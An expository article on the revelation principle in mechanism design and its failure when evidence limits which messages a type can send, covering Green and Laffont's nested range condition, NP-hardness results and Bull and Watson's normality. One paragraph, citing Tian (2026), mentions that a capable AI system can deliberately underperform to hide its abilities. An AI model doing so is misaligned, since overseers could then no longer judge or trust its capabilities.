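# When the revelation principle fails because the messages a player can send depend on its private type

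## What does the revelation principle say, and where does its proof assume that anyone can say anything?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information. An auctioneer does not know what bidders would pay, and a regulator does not know a firm's true costs, yet both have to choose rules that will work when people act on their private information. The revelation principle is the theorem that any outcome a designer can achieve with some set of rules, however elaborate, the designer can also achieve by asking people to report what they know, under rules that give them no reason to lie. This makes the problem manageable, because anyone who wants to find the limits of what institutions can achieve needs to study only honest reporting.

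The usual proof assumes that every person can send every message, whatever that person knows. This is true of spoken claims, because anyone can utter any sentence, but not of messages that carry evidence. For example, only students can show a student card at a ticket counter. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, were the first to show that the revelation principle can fail in such cases, and they worked out the conditions under which it still holds.

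### A sale between two people who know only their own values

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through the sale of a single object between one seller and one possible buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely.

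A player's type is everything the player knows privately. In this sale it is only a value, but in general it also includes the messages or evidence available to the player. A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps the messages sent to an outcome, here whether the object changes hands and at what price. A social choice function specifies the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types. Suppose a mediator wants the object to change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, at a price halfway between the two values. The obvious mechanism is to ask both traders for their values and apply the formula.

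It does not work, because a seller who values the object at $0 and expects the buyer to be honest does better by lying. If the seller is honest, the price will be $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an average profit of $30. If the seller claims a value of $80, there will be no sale to the $20 buyer, but the $100 buyer will pay $90, so the average profit rises to $45. Honesty by both traders is therefore not a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that every type does as well as it can on average, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

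In a direct mechanism, the only messages are reports of a type. Economists call the mechanism incentive compatible, or truthful, when honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. Myerson finds a truthful plan for this sale by making trade less certain. If both traders are eager (a $0 seller and a $100 buyer), they trade at $50. If only the seller is eager, they trade with probability 5/6 at $20, and if only the buyer is eager, with probability 5/6 at $80. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, and so has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen. Among plans that treat the two traders alike and have two eager traders always trade at $50, no truthful one makes trade more likely.

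The original split-the-difference plan does have an equilibrium, but not an honest one. In it, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer tells the truth. The $100 buyer gets the object for $90, and would get nothing by claiming $20. The $20 buyer would lose money by claiming $100. The $0 seller prefers to exaggerate, as the figures above show, and the $80 seller would sell at a loss by claiming $0. Neither player therefore wants to deviate. The object sells for $90 whenever the buyer values it at $100, and otherwise does not sell.

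A mediator who foresaw this could have announced that result as the rule: a sale at $90 if the buyer reports $100 and no sale if the buyer reports $20, whatever the seller reports. The seller then has no reason to lie, the buyer's choice is unchanged, and so is the outcome for every combination of types. The revelation principle generalises this substitution to any mechanism and any equilibrium.

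### The theorem and its proof

A social choice function is implementable if some mechanism produces it in equilibrium. The revelation principle is the claim that if a social choice function is implementable, a truthful direct mechanism implements it.

To prove it, take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Fix one player, and let s(θ) be the message that this player sends in equilibrium when of type θ. Let U(m | θ) be the utility that the player expects on average, when of type θ, from sending message m while everyone else keeps to their equilibrium strategies. Because this is an equilibrium,

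U(s(θ) | θ) ≥ U(m | θ) for every message m.

We now build a direct mechanism, in which a mediator asks each player to report a type, works out the message a player of that type would have sent in the old equilibrium, and applies the old rule to those messages. If every player reports honestly, the messages are the same as in the old equilibrium, and so is the outcome.

It remains to check that honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose the player is of type θ but reports θ′, while the others are honest. The mediator will enter s(θ′) on the player's behalf, so the lie is worth U(s(θ′) | θ). Honesty is optimal if

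U(s(θ) | θ) ≥ U(s(θ′) | θ) for every type θ′.

This follows from the equilibrium condition, with s(θ′) in place of m. A player who lies in the direct mechanism gets the result of a message that the player could have sent in the old mechanism but chose not to. The same holds for every player and every type, which completes the proof. If some players randomise in the old equilibrium, the mediator randomises for them with the same probabilities. Myerson explains that a player who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by lying to himself under his old strategy, and "nobody can gain by lying to himself". His version is also more general in a way that matters for evidence, because it covers actions that the players choose for themselves. The mediator recommends an action to each player, and the players find it best to obey.

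The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the theorem to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several groups of economists independently extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium in the late 1970s. Myerson then developed its most general form and applied it to regulation and auction theory. To use the theorem, a theorist finds the best truthful direct mechanism by maximising an objective subject to a list of inequalities, then translates the answer into a more realistic institution.

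Some failures of the principle have nothing to do with evidence. Wu (2020), in *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action*, mentions Bester and Strausz's finding that the principle may fail when the designer's commitment is imperfect, and Epstein and Peters's finding that it fails when several designers compete. Another difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. The proof shows that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others in which everybody lies. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in all environments only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

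Whitmeyer's construction shows why. Two agents each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so a direct mechanism has a good equilibrium and a bad one. An indirect mechanism can add a message that is better for an agent than any lie but worse than honesty once nobody lies, which leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't include this extra message because it has exactly as many reports as there are types. The literature on evidence mostly uses the optimistic standard, under which one good equilibrium is enough.

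### Messages that only some types can send

Let M(θ) be the set of messages that a player of type θ can send. The proof assumed that M(θ) is the same for every type. If sending a message also has no direct effect on payoffs, economists call the messages cheap talk. Evidence is a message or object that only some types can produce, so producing it rules out the other types. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, give the example of a deed to a house. Someone who shows a deed in their own name proves that they have either owned a house or obtained a forgery.

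Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, uses a simple example to distinguish claims from evidence. A person with $10 in his pocket can claim to have $20 but cannot take $20 out, while a person with $20 can do both.

A player can hide a possession of this kind but can't produce one he doesn't have. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, imagine someone who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. He can put the coin on the table only if he has it, but he can leave the table empty either way, because no court can search every place where he might have hidden it. Cancelled cheques, bills of sale and certificates work the same way, and so do skills. In the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a pianist can play a sonata or bang on the keys, while someone who cannot play can only bang on the keys. Playing the sonata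 proves the ability, but no performance could prove that someone lacks it.

The same asymmetry occurs in ordinary commerce. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) describes sellers who offer discounts to students or veterans and send the buyer to a website that asks for a student card or a company email address. If the buyer supplies nothing, the seller cannot tell whether the buyer lacks the proof or is withholding it.

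With evidence in play, the proof of the revelation principle goes wrong at its last step. An equilibrium now guarantees only that

U(s(θ) | θ) ≥ U(m | θ) for every message m in M(θ),

since a player cannot deviate to a message that the player is unable to send. The direct mechanism still needs type θ to have no wish to report θ′, for every θ′. If s(θ′) lies outside M(θ), the old equilibrium offers no assurance of that. The mediator who enters s(θ′) on the liar's behalf hands the liar the result of a message that the liar could never have sent. Truth-telling therefore requires more inequalities than the old equilibrium did, and some of the extra ones may be false.

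Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show this with two types and two outcomes. Both types prefer outcome x1 to outcome x2. Type θ1 can present either of two pieces of evidence, e1 or e2, but not both, and type θ2 can present only e2. The designer wants θ1 to get x1 and θ2 to get x2. A mechanism that gives x1 for e1 and x2 for e2 achieves this, because θ1 presents e1 to get the better outcome and θ2 can present only e2. At the ticket counter, x1 would be the student price, x2 the full price, e1 a student card and e2 showing no card.

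The construction from the proof yields a direct mechanism that gives x1 to whoever reports θ1 and x2 to whoever reports θ2. Type θ2 reports θ1 to get x1, so the mechanism is not truthful. The evidence mechanism did not allow this deviation. The only one it allowed was for θ1 to present e2, which would leave θ1 worse off. A cleverer rule for unsupported reports would not help. If both types can send the same messages and both want x1, each will choose whichever message makes x1 most likely, so the designer cannot treat them differently.

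Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz trace the problem to John Harsanyi's 1967 account of games with private information, on which mechanism design rests. In that account, all types of a player have the same strategies. Harsanyi foresaw the problem and proposed treating a strategy that a type lacks as one that is available to it but has an extremely low payoff.

### Free reports and limited reports

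"The revelation principle fails" can mean two different things in this literature. In the example just given, it means that free reports, which are claims about one's type that anybody can make, cannot copy the evidence mechanism. That is hardly surprising, since a designer who uses only free reports has discarded the evidence. The natural response is to let a player claim to be θ′ only if the player can back the claim up. Green and Laffont set up their model this way. In their main version, the messages are the names of types, and M(θ) is the list of types that θ can report, which always includes θ itself.

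With limited reports, a truthful direct mechanism works in the two-type example. Let presenting e1 count as the report "θ1" and presenting e2 as the report "θ2". Then M(θ1) contains both reports and M(θ2) contains only θ2. The rule that gives x1 for the report θ1 and x2 for the report θ2 is direct. Type θ1 reports truthfully because it prefers to, and type θ2 does so because it has no other report available. A ticket clerk uses this mechanism when he ignores a buyer's claim to be a student unless the buyer shows a student card.

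Limiting the reports does not always repair the proof, and this is the harder kind of failure. Suppose θ can report θ′. In the original equilibrium, θ′ may have sent some other report θ″, which θ′ can send and θ cannot. The truthful version of the mechanism must assign to the report θ′ the outcome that used to go with θ″, so type θ can now get that previously unreachable outcome by reporting θ′. Green and Laffont gave a case with three types in which the designer gets the desired outcomes only because one type misreports.

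The copy works only if every type that can report θ′ either can also send whatever θ′ used to send or does not want the outcome that comes with it. Bull and Watson prove a version of the principle for evidence, and at this step they need a special condition on the evidence to ensure that every deviation available in the new mechanism corresponds to one that was feasible in the old. When the principle fails, finding a good mechanism is much harder. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding an optimal mechanism is then NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly), even with only two outcomes and the same preferences for all types.

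## When can a mechanism that relies on lies do what no truthful one can?

Limits on which types an agent can report may break the revelation principle. Green and Laffont showed this with an example small enough to check by hand and found exactly which limits leave the principle intact.

Their model has a designer and a single agent, whose type θ belongs to a finite set. The designer announces an outcome function g, which assigns an outcome to each possible report, and the agent picks a report in M(θ) whose outcome it likes best. If the truth is among the best reports, the agent tells the truth. With only one agent, there is no one else's behavior to predict, so any failure of the revelation principle comes only from the limits on reports.

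A social choice function f is implementable in this model if some mechanism g leads every type θ to the outcome f(θ). It is truthfully implementable if some g does this while every type reports truthfully. The report θ must then lead to f(θ), so g and f are the same function, and a designer looking for a truthful mechanism has to check only f itself.

### A rule that works because one type lies

Strausz restates the example with these numbers:

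| Type | Reports it can send | Utility from x1 | Utility from x2 | Outcome the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | θ1, θ2 | 10 | 15 | x1 |
| θ2 | θ2, θ3 | 5 | 10 | x2 |
| θ3 | θ3 | 10 | 15 | x2 |

For example, a college may want to admit middling (θ2) and strong (θ3) applicants but not weak ones (θ1). Every applicant prefers a place (x2) to a rejection (x1). A weak applicant can pass for a middling one, and a middling applicant can pass for a strong one, but a weak applicant cannot pass for a strong one.

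The designer can give every type its intended outcome by admitting only applicants who present themselves as strong, so that g(θ1) = g(θ2) = x1 and g(θ3) = x2. Type θ1 gets x1, worth 10 to it, whichever of its two reports it sends. Type θ2 lies and reports θ3, because that gets it x2, worth 10, while the truth would get it x1, worth 5. Type θ3 can only report θ3 and gets x2.

A truthful mechanism would have to assign x2 to the report θ2, because type θ2 should get x2 when it reports honestly. But type θ1 can also send that report, which would give it a payoff of 15 instead of 10. The designer cannot remove this incentive by assigning a better outcome to the report θ1, because type θ1 is supposed to get x1.

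The rule that admits only the "strong" is the only one that works. Type θ1 wants x2 but must not get it, so both reports it can send, θ1 and θ2, must lead to x1. Type θ2 can then get x2 only by reporting θ3.

This lie does not deceive the designer, who knows that the report θ3 may come from θ2 or θ3 and wants to treat the two types alike. The report is useful because θ1 cannot send it, whereas both θ1 and θ2 can report θ2, so that report does not separate them. A middling applicant who passes for strong therefore proves that they are not weak.

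The same reasoning gives a general test whenever all types rank the outcomes in the same strict order, as they do here. If a type can send a report that leads to a better outcome than the designer intends for it, it will do so, and the mechanism fails. Each type therefore needs at least one report that no type with a worse intended outcome can send. This condition is also sufficient, because the designer can attach to each report the worst of the outcomes intended for the types able to send it. No type can then get a better outcome than intended, and each type can get its intended outcome by sending a report that types with worse intended outcomes cannot send.

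In a truthful mechanism, every type's own name must be a protected report. Under a shared ranking, a mechanism that relies on lies therefore does what no truthful one can when every type has a protected report but at least one type's own name is not protected.

### The nested range condition

The nested range condition in Green and Laffont's theorem depends only on M, not on the types' preferences or the designer's aim. It requires that if θ can report θ′, then θ can also report everything θ′ can report. In symbols, if θ′ ∈ M(θ), then M(θ′) ⊆ M(θ).

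The condition is easier to see in a diagram with an arrow from each type to every other type it can report. The condition holds if the arrows are transitive, meaning that whenever one arrow leads from θ to θ′ and another from θ′ to a third type θ″, there is also an arrow directly from θ to θ″. In the college example, arrows run from θ1 to θ2 and from θ2 to θ3, but none runs from θ1 to θ3.

By the theorem, if M satisfies the condition, every implementable social choice function is truthfully implementable. If M violates it, then for some preferences there is a social choice function that some mechanism implements but no truthful mechanism does.

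To prove the first half, suppose g implements f, and let r(θ) be the report that type θ sends under g, so that g(r(θ)) = f(θ). Replace g with the truthful candidate, which attaches f(θ) to the report θ. We have to check that no type wants to lie. Take a type θ and a type θ′ that it can report. Reporting θ′ now gives θ the outcome f(θ′), which is what the report r(θ′) used to give. Since r(θ′) is in M(θ′), and M(θ′) is a subset of M(θ), type θ could have sent r(θ′) under the old mechanism. It chose r(θ) instead, so

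u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ),

where u(x, θ) is the utility of outcome x to type θ. The lie does not pay, and the same argument covers every other lie that any type can tell.

For the second half, suppose M violates the condition. Then there are three types with θ2 in M(θ1) and θ3 in M(θ2), but θ3 not in M(θ1). The three must be different, because every type can report itself, so if any two were the same, θ3 would be in M(θ1). There may be other types, with any pattern of possible reports among them. Let every type prefer x2 to x1, and let the designer attach x2 to the report θ3 and x1 to every other report. Then the types that can report θ3 get x2, and the rest get x1. Let the designer's aim f be this outcome, which the mechanism implements by construction. Under f, θ1 gets x1 and θ2 gets x2. A truthful mechanism for f would have to attach x2 to the report θ2, but then θ1 would send that report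 and get x2 as well. So no truthful mechanism implements f.

This construction needs only two outcomes and gives every type the same preferences, so the condition is no weaker when all types want the same thing. The construction also needs three types, so the condition always holds when there are only two.

### What the designer may do with the reports

In Green and Laffont's model, the agent sends one report from M(θ) and nothing else, and the designer must assign an outcome to every report. Strausz gives two variations on the example, with the same message sets, in which these restrictions matter.

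One of them has a third outcome, x3, which every type finds as good as x2. The designer wants x1 for θ1, x2 for θ2 and x3 for θ3. As before, the reports θ1 and θ2 both have to lead to x1, so θ2 and θ3 both report θ3 and the designer cannot tell them apart. The designer can separate them by asking anyone who reports θ3 to add a cheap-talk message, "a" for x2 or "b" for x3. Types θ2 and θ3 are indifferent between these outcomes, so they have no reason to add the wrong letter.

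The other variation gives each type its less preferred outcome. Type θ1 prefers x2 and should get x1, while θ2 and θ3 prefer x1 and should get x2. The report θ2 now causes a problem, because both θ1 and θ2 can send it. If it leads to x1, θ2 will send it to get x1, and if it leads to x2, θ1 will send it to get x2. A designer who can refuse to accept the report θ2 avoids this problem. Type θ1 can then send only θ1, which leads to x1, and types θ2 and θ3 can send only θ3, which leads to x2.

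Both variations necessarily violate the nested range condition. The first half of the proof required only that θ could have sent whatever θ′ sent in the old mechanism. If θ can send every report that θ′ can, this remains true when the agent adds cheap talk, since every type can add the same words, and when the designer bans some reports, since a ban applies to every type. Under the condition, therefore, the simple truthful mechanism does as well as any mechanism that adds talk or bans reports. Without the condition, a mechanism that adds talk or bans reports may achieve something that none of Green and Laffont's mechanisms can, whether truthful or not.

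### A violation does not condemn every problem

A violation shows only that some combination of preferences and aims needs a lie. The combination at hand may be a harmless one.

In the college example, the revelation principle fails for only one of the designer's eight possible aims, each a choice of which of the three types should get x2 rather than x1. Given the preferences and message sets in the table, truthful mechanisms can achieve four aims: x2 for nobody, for θ1 alone, for θ1 and θ2, and for everybody. No mechanism in the model can achieve three others: x2 for θ2 alone, for θ3 alone, and for θ1 and θ3. The remaining aim, x2 for θ2 and θ3, can be achieved, but not truthfully. If θ1 preferred x1, a truthful mechanism could achieve that aim too, although the message sets would still violate the condition.

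So a designer with a particular aim can first check whether a truthful mechanism achieves it. The nested range condition matters only if none does. In that case, the aim is impossible if M satisfies the condition, but a mechanism that relies on lies may still achieve it if M violates the condition.

### Which limits on lying satisfy the condition?

Suppose types are levels on a scale, and an agent can understate its level but never overstate it. An agent that can report a lower level can also report anything lower still, so the condition holds. Evidence that people can hide but not fake, such as a student card, works this way. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* mentions a standard example in which a person can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. The condition holds for the same reason when an agent can overstate its level but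 not understate it. It also holds in the two extreme cases, where an agent can report anything or only the truth.

If the agent can overstate its level by at most one, as in the college example, the condition fails as soon as there are three levels. It can also fail under a looser limit. If agents can overstate by up to five levels, the lowest type can claim to be level six, and a level-six type can claim to be level eleven, but the lowest type cannot claim to be level eleven. The condition holds only if the limit is so loose that the lowest type can claim to be the highest.

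The same thing happens wherever a check has a tolerance. If an inspector accepts any figure within 5 per cent of the true one, a firm with costs of 100 can report 105 and a firm with costs of 105 can report 110, but the first firm cannot report 110. It also happens when forgery is limited. If applicants can fake only one certificate, someone with none can claim one and someone with one can claim two, but someone with none cannot claim two. If applicants can only withhold certificates, the condition holds. It tends to hold when the rules restrict the direction of a lie and to fail when they restrict its size.

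This makes the condition demanding. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, restated it in economic terms and concluded that it "may be too restrictive". Strausz accepts that the condition arises naturally in many practical settings, but credits Singh and Wittman with natural examples of economic environments that violate it. Such examples are probably not rare, since small exaggerations are common in economic life.

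They dropped the requirement of honesty and asked which social choice functions some mechanism can implement. For a designer facing one agent whose preferences satisfy a unanimity condition, they found necessary and sufficient conditions that apply whatever the agent can and cannot report. They also allowed compensating payments, and showed that partial verification can then make efficient trade possible between a buyer and a seller who could not otherwise achieve it. The theorem itself is correct, but they question how often a theorist can expect to use it. The examples of tolerance and small-scale forgery suggest that a theorist should check the theorem's condition before relying on it.

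*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026) proves a revelation principle for a designer who deals over many periods with an AI agent whose capabilities and objectives are private. Tian starts from a relation that says which types can imitate which others, and takes it to be transitive because an agent can withhold evidence but not fabricate it. For example, a capable system can underperform on purpose, but a less capable one cannot fake a skill it lacks. Tian also assumes "verification consistency", which means that if one type can imitate another, it can send every message the other can send. The proof uses this assumption at the same step where Green and Laffont need nested message sets, to ensure that a type that lies to the new mechanism could have sent the imitated type's message in the old one. The theorem therefore still assumes the nested range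 condition, and extends its consequences to settings where the agent's type changes over time and the agent also chooses hidden actions. If a system could make itself look slightly more capable than it is, but not much more, the assumption could fail just as it does for the college.

### Recognising an aim that only lies can achieve

A designer can test whether a truthful mechanism works by comparing, for each type and each other type it can report, the utility of the two intended outcomes. With 100 types, this takes at most 9,900 comparisons. When the condition fails and no truthful mechanism works, one that relies on lies might still work, but there are far too many possible mechanisms to try them all. With 100 types and two outcomes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ outcome functions.

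No quick test is known that always tells whether a mechanism that relies on lies can succeed where every truthful one fails. Auletta, Penna and colleagues prove in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize* that deciding whether a given social choice function is implementable is NP-hard, even with one agent and two outcomes, and even when the designer already knows that no truthful mechanism implements it. They conclude that there is no simple description of the social choice functions for which a dishonest mechanism is worth looking for.

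The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a mechanism design problem. Each puzzle has variables, which may be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Computer scientists have long known that 3SAT is NP-hard. If every such puzzle can be translated into a question about implementability, a fast method for recognising implementable functions would also solve every puzzle.

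The translation uses two outcomes, T and F. For each variable there is a type t that prefers F but should get T. It can report t or u, so both reports must lead to T. Type u prefers F and should get F. Its own name leads to T, so it has to lie, and it has two lies available, v and w. At least one of them must lead to F. This is the college example again, with t in the place of the weak applicant and u in the place of the middling one. The difference is that the middling applicant had only one useful lie, while u has two. The designer has to choose which of them will work. If v leads to F, the variable is false, and if w leads to F, it is true. (Types v and w should themselves get T, and each has a spare report that gives it T when its own name does not.)

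Each clause adds two types, c and d. Type c prefers T but should get F, and it can report c or d, so both reports must lead to F. Type d prefers T and should get T, so it also has to lie. The only lies it can tell are the reports that correspond to the three parts of its clause. The report is v if the variable must be true to satisfy that part, and w if it must be false. At least one of these reports must lead to T, and given the choice made for the variables, a report can do so only if its part of the clause is satisfied. The designer can therefore give every type the outcome it should get if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

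The difficulty of the recognition problem depends on how many lies each type has available. If every type has at most one, Auletta and colleagues give a fast method, which translates the problem into 2-satisfiability, a logic problem that computers solve quickly. Allowing three lies makes the problem NP-hard, and they left the case of two lies open. Recognition is no easier in general with several agents, since the one-agent problem is a special case. Payments to the agent change the nested range condition, and Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledged a mistake in their own statement of the version with payments in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*.

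NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among large problems. With two outcomes, a designer facing three types can try all eight outcome functions, as above, and a computer can try all of the roughly one million functions for twenty types.

### Choosing the best aim when everyone wants the same thing

The 3SAT construction needs some types that prefer T and others that prefer F. When all types rank the outcomes alike, the test for protected reports quickly determines whether a given aim is achievable. But a designer seldom has one fixed aim. A college, for example, would like to admit some applicants and reject others, and if it cannot get every decision right, it wants to make the least harmful mistakes. It then has to choose among all the achievable aims, which is hard even when all types share a ranking.

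*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves this with a different puzzle, MinSAT, which asks for values of the variables that satisfy as few clauses as possible. Each variable stands for an applicant the college badly wants to admit, and each clause stands for one it would rather reject. Each variable also has two more applicants, labelled "true" and "false", and the college does not care whether it admits them.

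The neutral applicants can only present themselves as they are. A variable applicant can also pass for either of its two neutral applicants. A clause applicant can pass for any variable applicant, and for those neutral applicants whose labels would satisfy the clause. The college loses 1 for each clause applicant it admits, and it loses more by rejecting one variable applicant than by admitting all the clause applicants.

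If the college admits people who present themselves as variable applicants, every clause applicant gets in by claiming to be one. The college does better to reject anyone who makes that claim and admit the variable applicants when they falsely present themselves as neutral applicants. Each variable has two neutral applicants, and the college needs to accept claims to be only one of them. Choosing which one amounts to choosing a value for the variable. A clause applicant gets in, at a cost of 1, exactly when the chosen values satisfy its clause. The total cost is therefore the number of satisfied clauses, so a college that could always find its minimum-cost mechanism could solve MinSAT. The result covers mechanisms with and without lotteries.

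### What becomes easier when the designer can assume honesty

If M satisfies the nested range condition, the designer can ignore all these mechanisms that rely on lies and choose only the probabilities with which each type gets each outcome. For a mechanism to be truthful, no type can expect to do better with another report it can send than with the truth, and each such requirement is a linear inequality in these probabilities. The designer's expected cost is also linear in them, so whatever the types' preferences, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

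Finding the best truthful mechanism is still NP-hard in general if the designer cannot use lotteries, even when the revelation principle holds. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves this for as few as three outcomes and for single-peaked preferences, meaning that the outcomes lie along a line and each type likes them less the further they are from its favourite.

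When all types rank the outcomes alike, however, the same paper gives a fast method that needs no lotteries. It turns the problem into finding the lowest-cost way to cut a network. Each type has its own chain of links, one for each outcome, and cutting a link gives the type that outcome at the cost the designer attaches to it. Links between the chains have infinite cost and are placed so that any cut avoiding them gives each type an outcome at least as good as it would get by reporting any other type it can. Every cut with finite cost therefore corresponds to a truthful mechanism with the same cost, and standard algorithms find the lowest-cost cut quickly. The method uses only the order in which the types rank the outcomes, so the designer doesn't need to know how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

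Lotteries can still reduce the designer's cost, and the saving can be arbitrarily large. They bring no benefit if the designer's cost is convex in the agent's utility, meaning that each extra unit of utility adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. The paper uses this fact to find the best lottery quickly too. It replaces the true costs with a convex version, solves that problem without lotteries, and translates the answer back. No type needs a lottery over more than two outcomes.

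The paper also extends these methods to designers whose cost depends on the whole combination of outcomes, such as a university with a budget. The cost must then be submodular. This means that if we rearrange any two assignments of outcomes so that one gives each type the better of its two outcomes and the other gives each type the worse, their total cost does not rise. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, study the wider case in which lies are possible but costly. They note that the revelation principle can fail there too, and that NP-hardness results follow.

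A designer can run the algorithms for truthful mechanisms even when M violates the nested range condition, but they will find only the best honest mechanism, which may be much worse than the best mechanism overall. In the college example, any honest rule must treat weak applicants at least as well as middling ones, and middling ones at least as well as strong ones, because otherwise someone would exaggerate. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, the best honest rule admits everybody when weak applicants are in the minority and nobody when they are in the majority, and lotteries do not improve on this. With 40 weak applicants and 60 others, the best honest rule makes 40 mistakes, while the rule that admits everyone who claims to be strong makes none.

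## What replaces truthful reporting when agents can both talk and show evidence?

The college's rule depends on a lie only because a report in Green and Laffont's model serves as both a claim and evidence. A middling applicant who reports "strong" makes a false claim but also proves that they are not weak. In practice, people usually make claims and prove them separately, as when an applicant fills in a form and attaches documents.

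To separate claims from evidence in the three-type example, suppose each report corresponds to a document, e1, e2 or e3, and let E(θ) be the set of documents that a player of type θ can show. The weak applicant has E(θ1) = {e1, e2}, the middling one has E(θ2) = {e2, e3}, and the strong one has E(θ3) = {e3}. Each applicant can show one document and say anything. As before, the college admits whoever shows e3 and rejects everyone else, but the middling applicant can now write "middling" on the form and attach e3. The written claim is truthful, and the outcomes are the same. If e3 is a certificate from an exam that both middling and strong applicants can pass, showing it isn't dishonest either. It looked like a lie in the original model only because it was named after the strong type.

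### Evidence that only its holder can decide to show

Bull and Watson build this separation into mechanism design. The designer chooses what words the players may use and what outcome follows from each combination of words and evidence. Each player then decides what to say and which item in E(θ) to show, and showing it does not directly lower the player's payoff. Bull and Watson call the decision about what to show inalienable, meaning that no mechanism can make it for the player.

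In the rare coin example, a finder can always hide the coin. The designer can set one outcome for showing the coin and another for showing nothing, but cannot force the finder to show it. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, explain that a threat is not the same as compulsion, because a penalty for showing nothing also falls on people who have nothing to show. By contrast, if the authorities know that a document is in a particular bank safe and can seize it, they can learn what it contains whatever its owner wants, so no incentive problem remains. Strausz argues that the classical revelation principle holds in full once the evidence counts as part of the outcome, but Bull and Watson treat evidence and outcome as separate.

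### Honest words, with whatever evidence works

Bull and Watson first prove what they call a weak revelation result. Suppose that some mechanism in which the players speak and show evidence at the same time implements a social choice function. Then another such mechanism implements it with every player truthfully reporting a type and showing some item of evidence. This holds whatever evidence each type has.

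The proof is close to the classical one. Let a player of type θ say m(θ) and show e(θ) in the old mechanism. In the new one, the player names a type and shows an item. If the player names θ′ and shows e, the mediator replaces θ′ with the message m(θ′) and applies the old rule to m(θ′) and e. An honest player who shows e(θ) gets the old outcome. A player who lies gets the outcome of saying m(θ′) and showing e, which was already possible in the old mechanism because anyone can say m(θ′) and the player has e. The classical proof failed because the mediator could give a liar the outcome of showing evidence the liar did not have, whereas here the mediator supplies only the message and the player must supply the evidence.

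The result is weak because it does not settle which evidence should go with which type. Bull and Watson's three-type example can be illustrated by an audition with time for only one piece. One pianist can play only classical music, one can play only blues, and a versatile one can play both. All of them want the job. If the employer wants anyone who can play classical music, the versatile pianist has to play a classical piece, because the blues pianist could copy her if playing blues got her the job. If the employer wants anyone who can play blues, the versatile pianist has to play blues for the same reason. The evidence that accompanies her honest claim to play both styles therefore depends on the employer's aim, and a theorist has to work it out separately for each aim.

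### Normality

Bull and Watson give a condition under which each type can use the same evidence for every aim. Evidence is normal if every type θ has an item e\*(θ) such that any type able to show it also has everything else that θ has. In symbols, for every type θ′,

if e\*(θ) ∈ E(θ′), then E(θ) ⊆ E(θ′).

They call e\*(θ) maximal evidence, because showing it proves as much as showing everything would. The coin is maximal evidence for someone who has found it, and an empty table is for someone who has not. The versatile pianist has no maximal evidence, because playing the classical piece rules out only the blues pianist, and playing the blues rules out only the classical pianist.

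Evidence is always normal if people can present any combination of their documents, because the full bundle then counts as one item. It can also be normal when they can't. For example, someone who holds two receipts but can show only one still has maximal evidence if nobody else could hold either receipt.

The three-type college example is not normal because the middling applicant has no maximal document. The weak applicant's e1 is maximal because no other type can show it. The strong applicant's only document, e3, is also maximal, because the one other type that can show it, the middling applicant, has everything the strong applicant has. The middling applicant has e2 and e3, but the weak applicant can also show e2 and lacks e3, while the strong applicant can also show e3 and lacks e2. So, as with the versatile pianist, neither piece of evidence alone proves as much as the two together.

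Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, had already identified an equivalent condition, which they called full reports. It requires that whenever a type's items would together prove something, one of those items proves it alone. Showing an item proves that the player belongs to the set of types that have it, so e2 proves "weak or middling" and e3 proves "middling or strong". Together they would prove "middling", but neither does so alone, so the condition fails here too.

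### A fixed meaning for each type's evidence

When evidence is normal, Bull and Watson's strong revelation result holds. Any implementable social choice function can be implemented by a mechanism in which a player of type θ says "θ" and shows e\*(θ). The player says and shows the same thing whichever function the designer wants to implement.

The proof again starts from a mechanism in which type θ says m(θ) and shows e(θ). In the new mechanism, a player who names θ′ and shows e\*(θ′) gets the outcome that θ′ used to get. A player whose item does not match the named type gets the outcome that the old rule attached to that item together with some fixed words. If type θ passes itself off as θ′, it must show e\*(θ′), so by normality it has everything that θ′ has, including e(θ′). It could therefore have copied θ′ in the old mechanism, and it chose not to. Showing a mismatched item does not help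 either, because θ could have shown that item with those words in the old mechanism. The mediator does substitute e(θ′) for e\*(θ′) this time, but only for a player who has proved that he has both.

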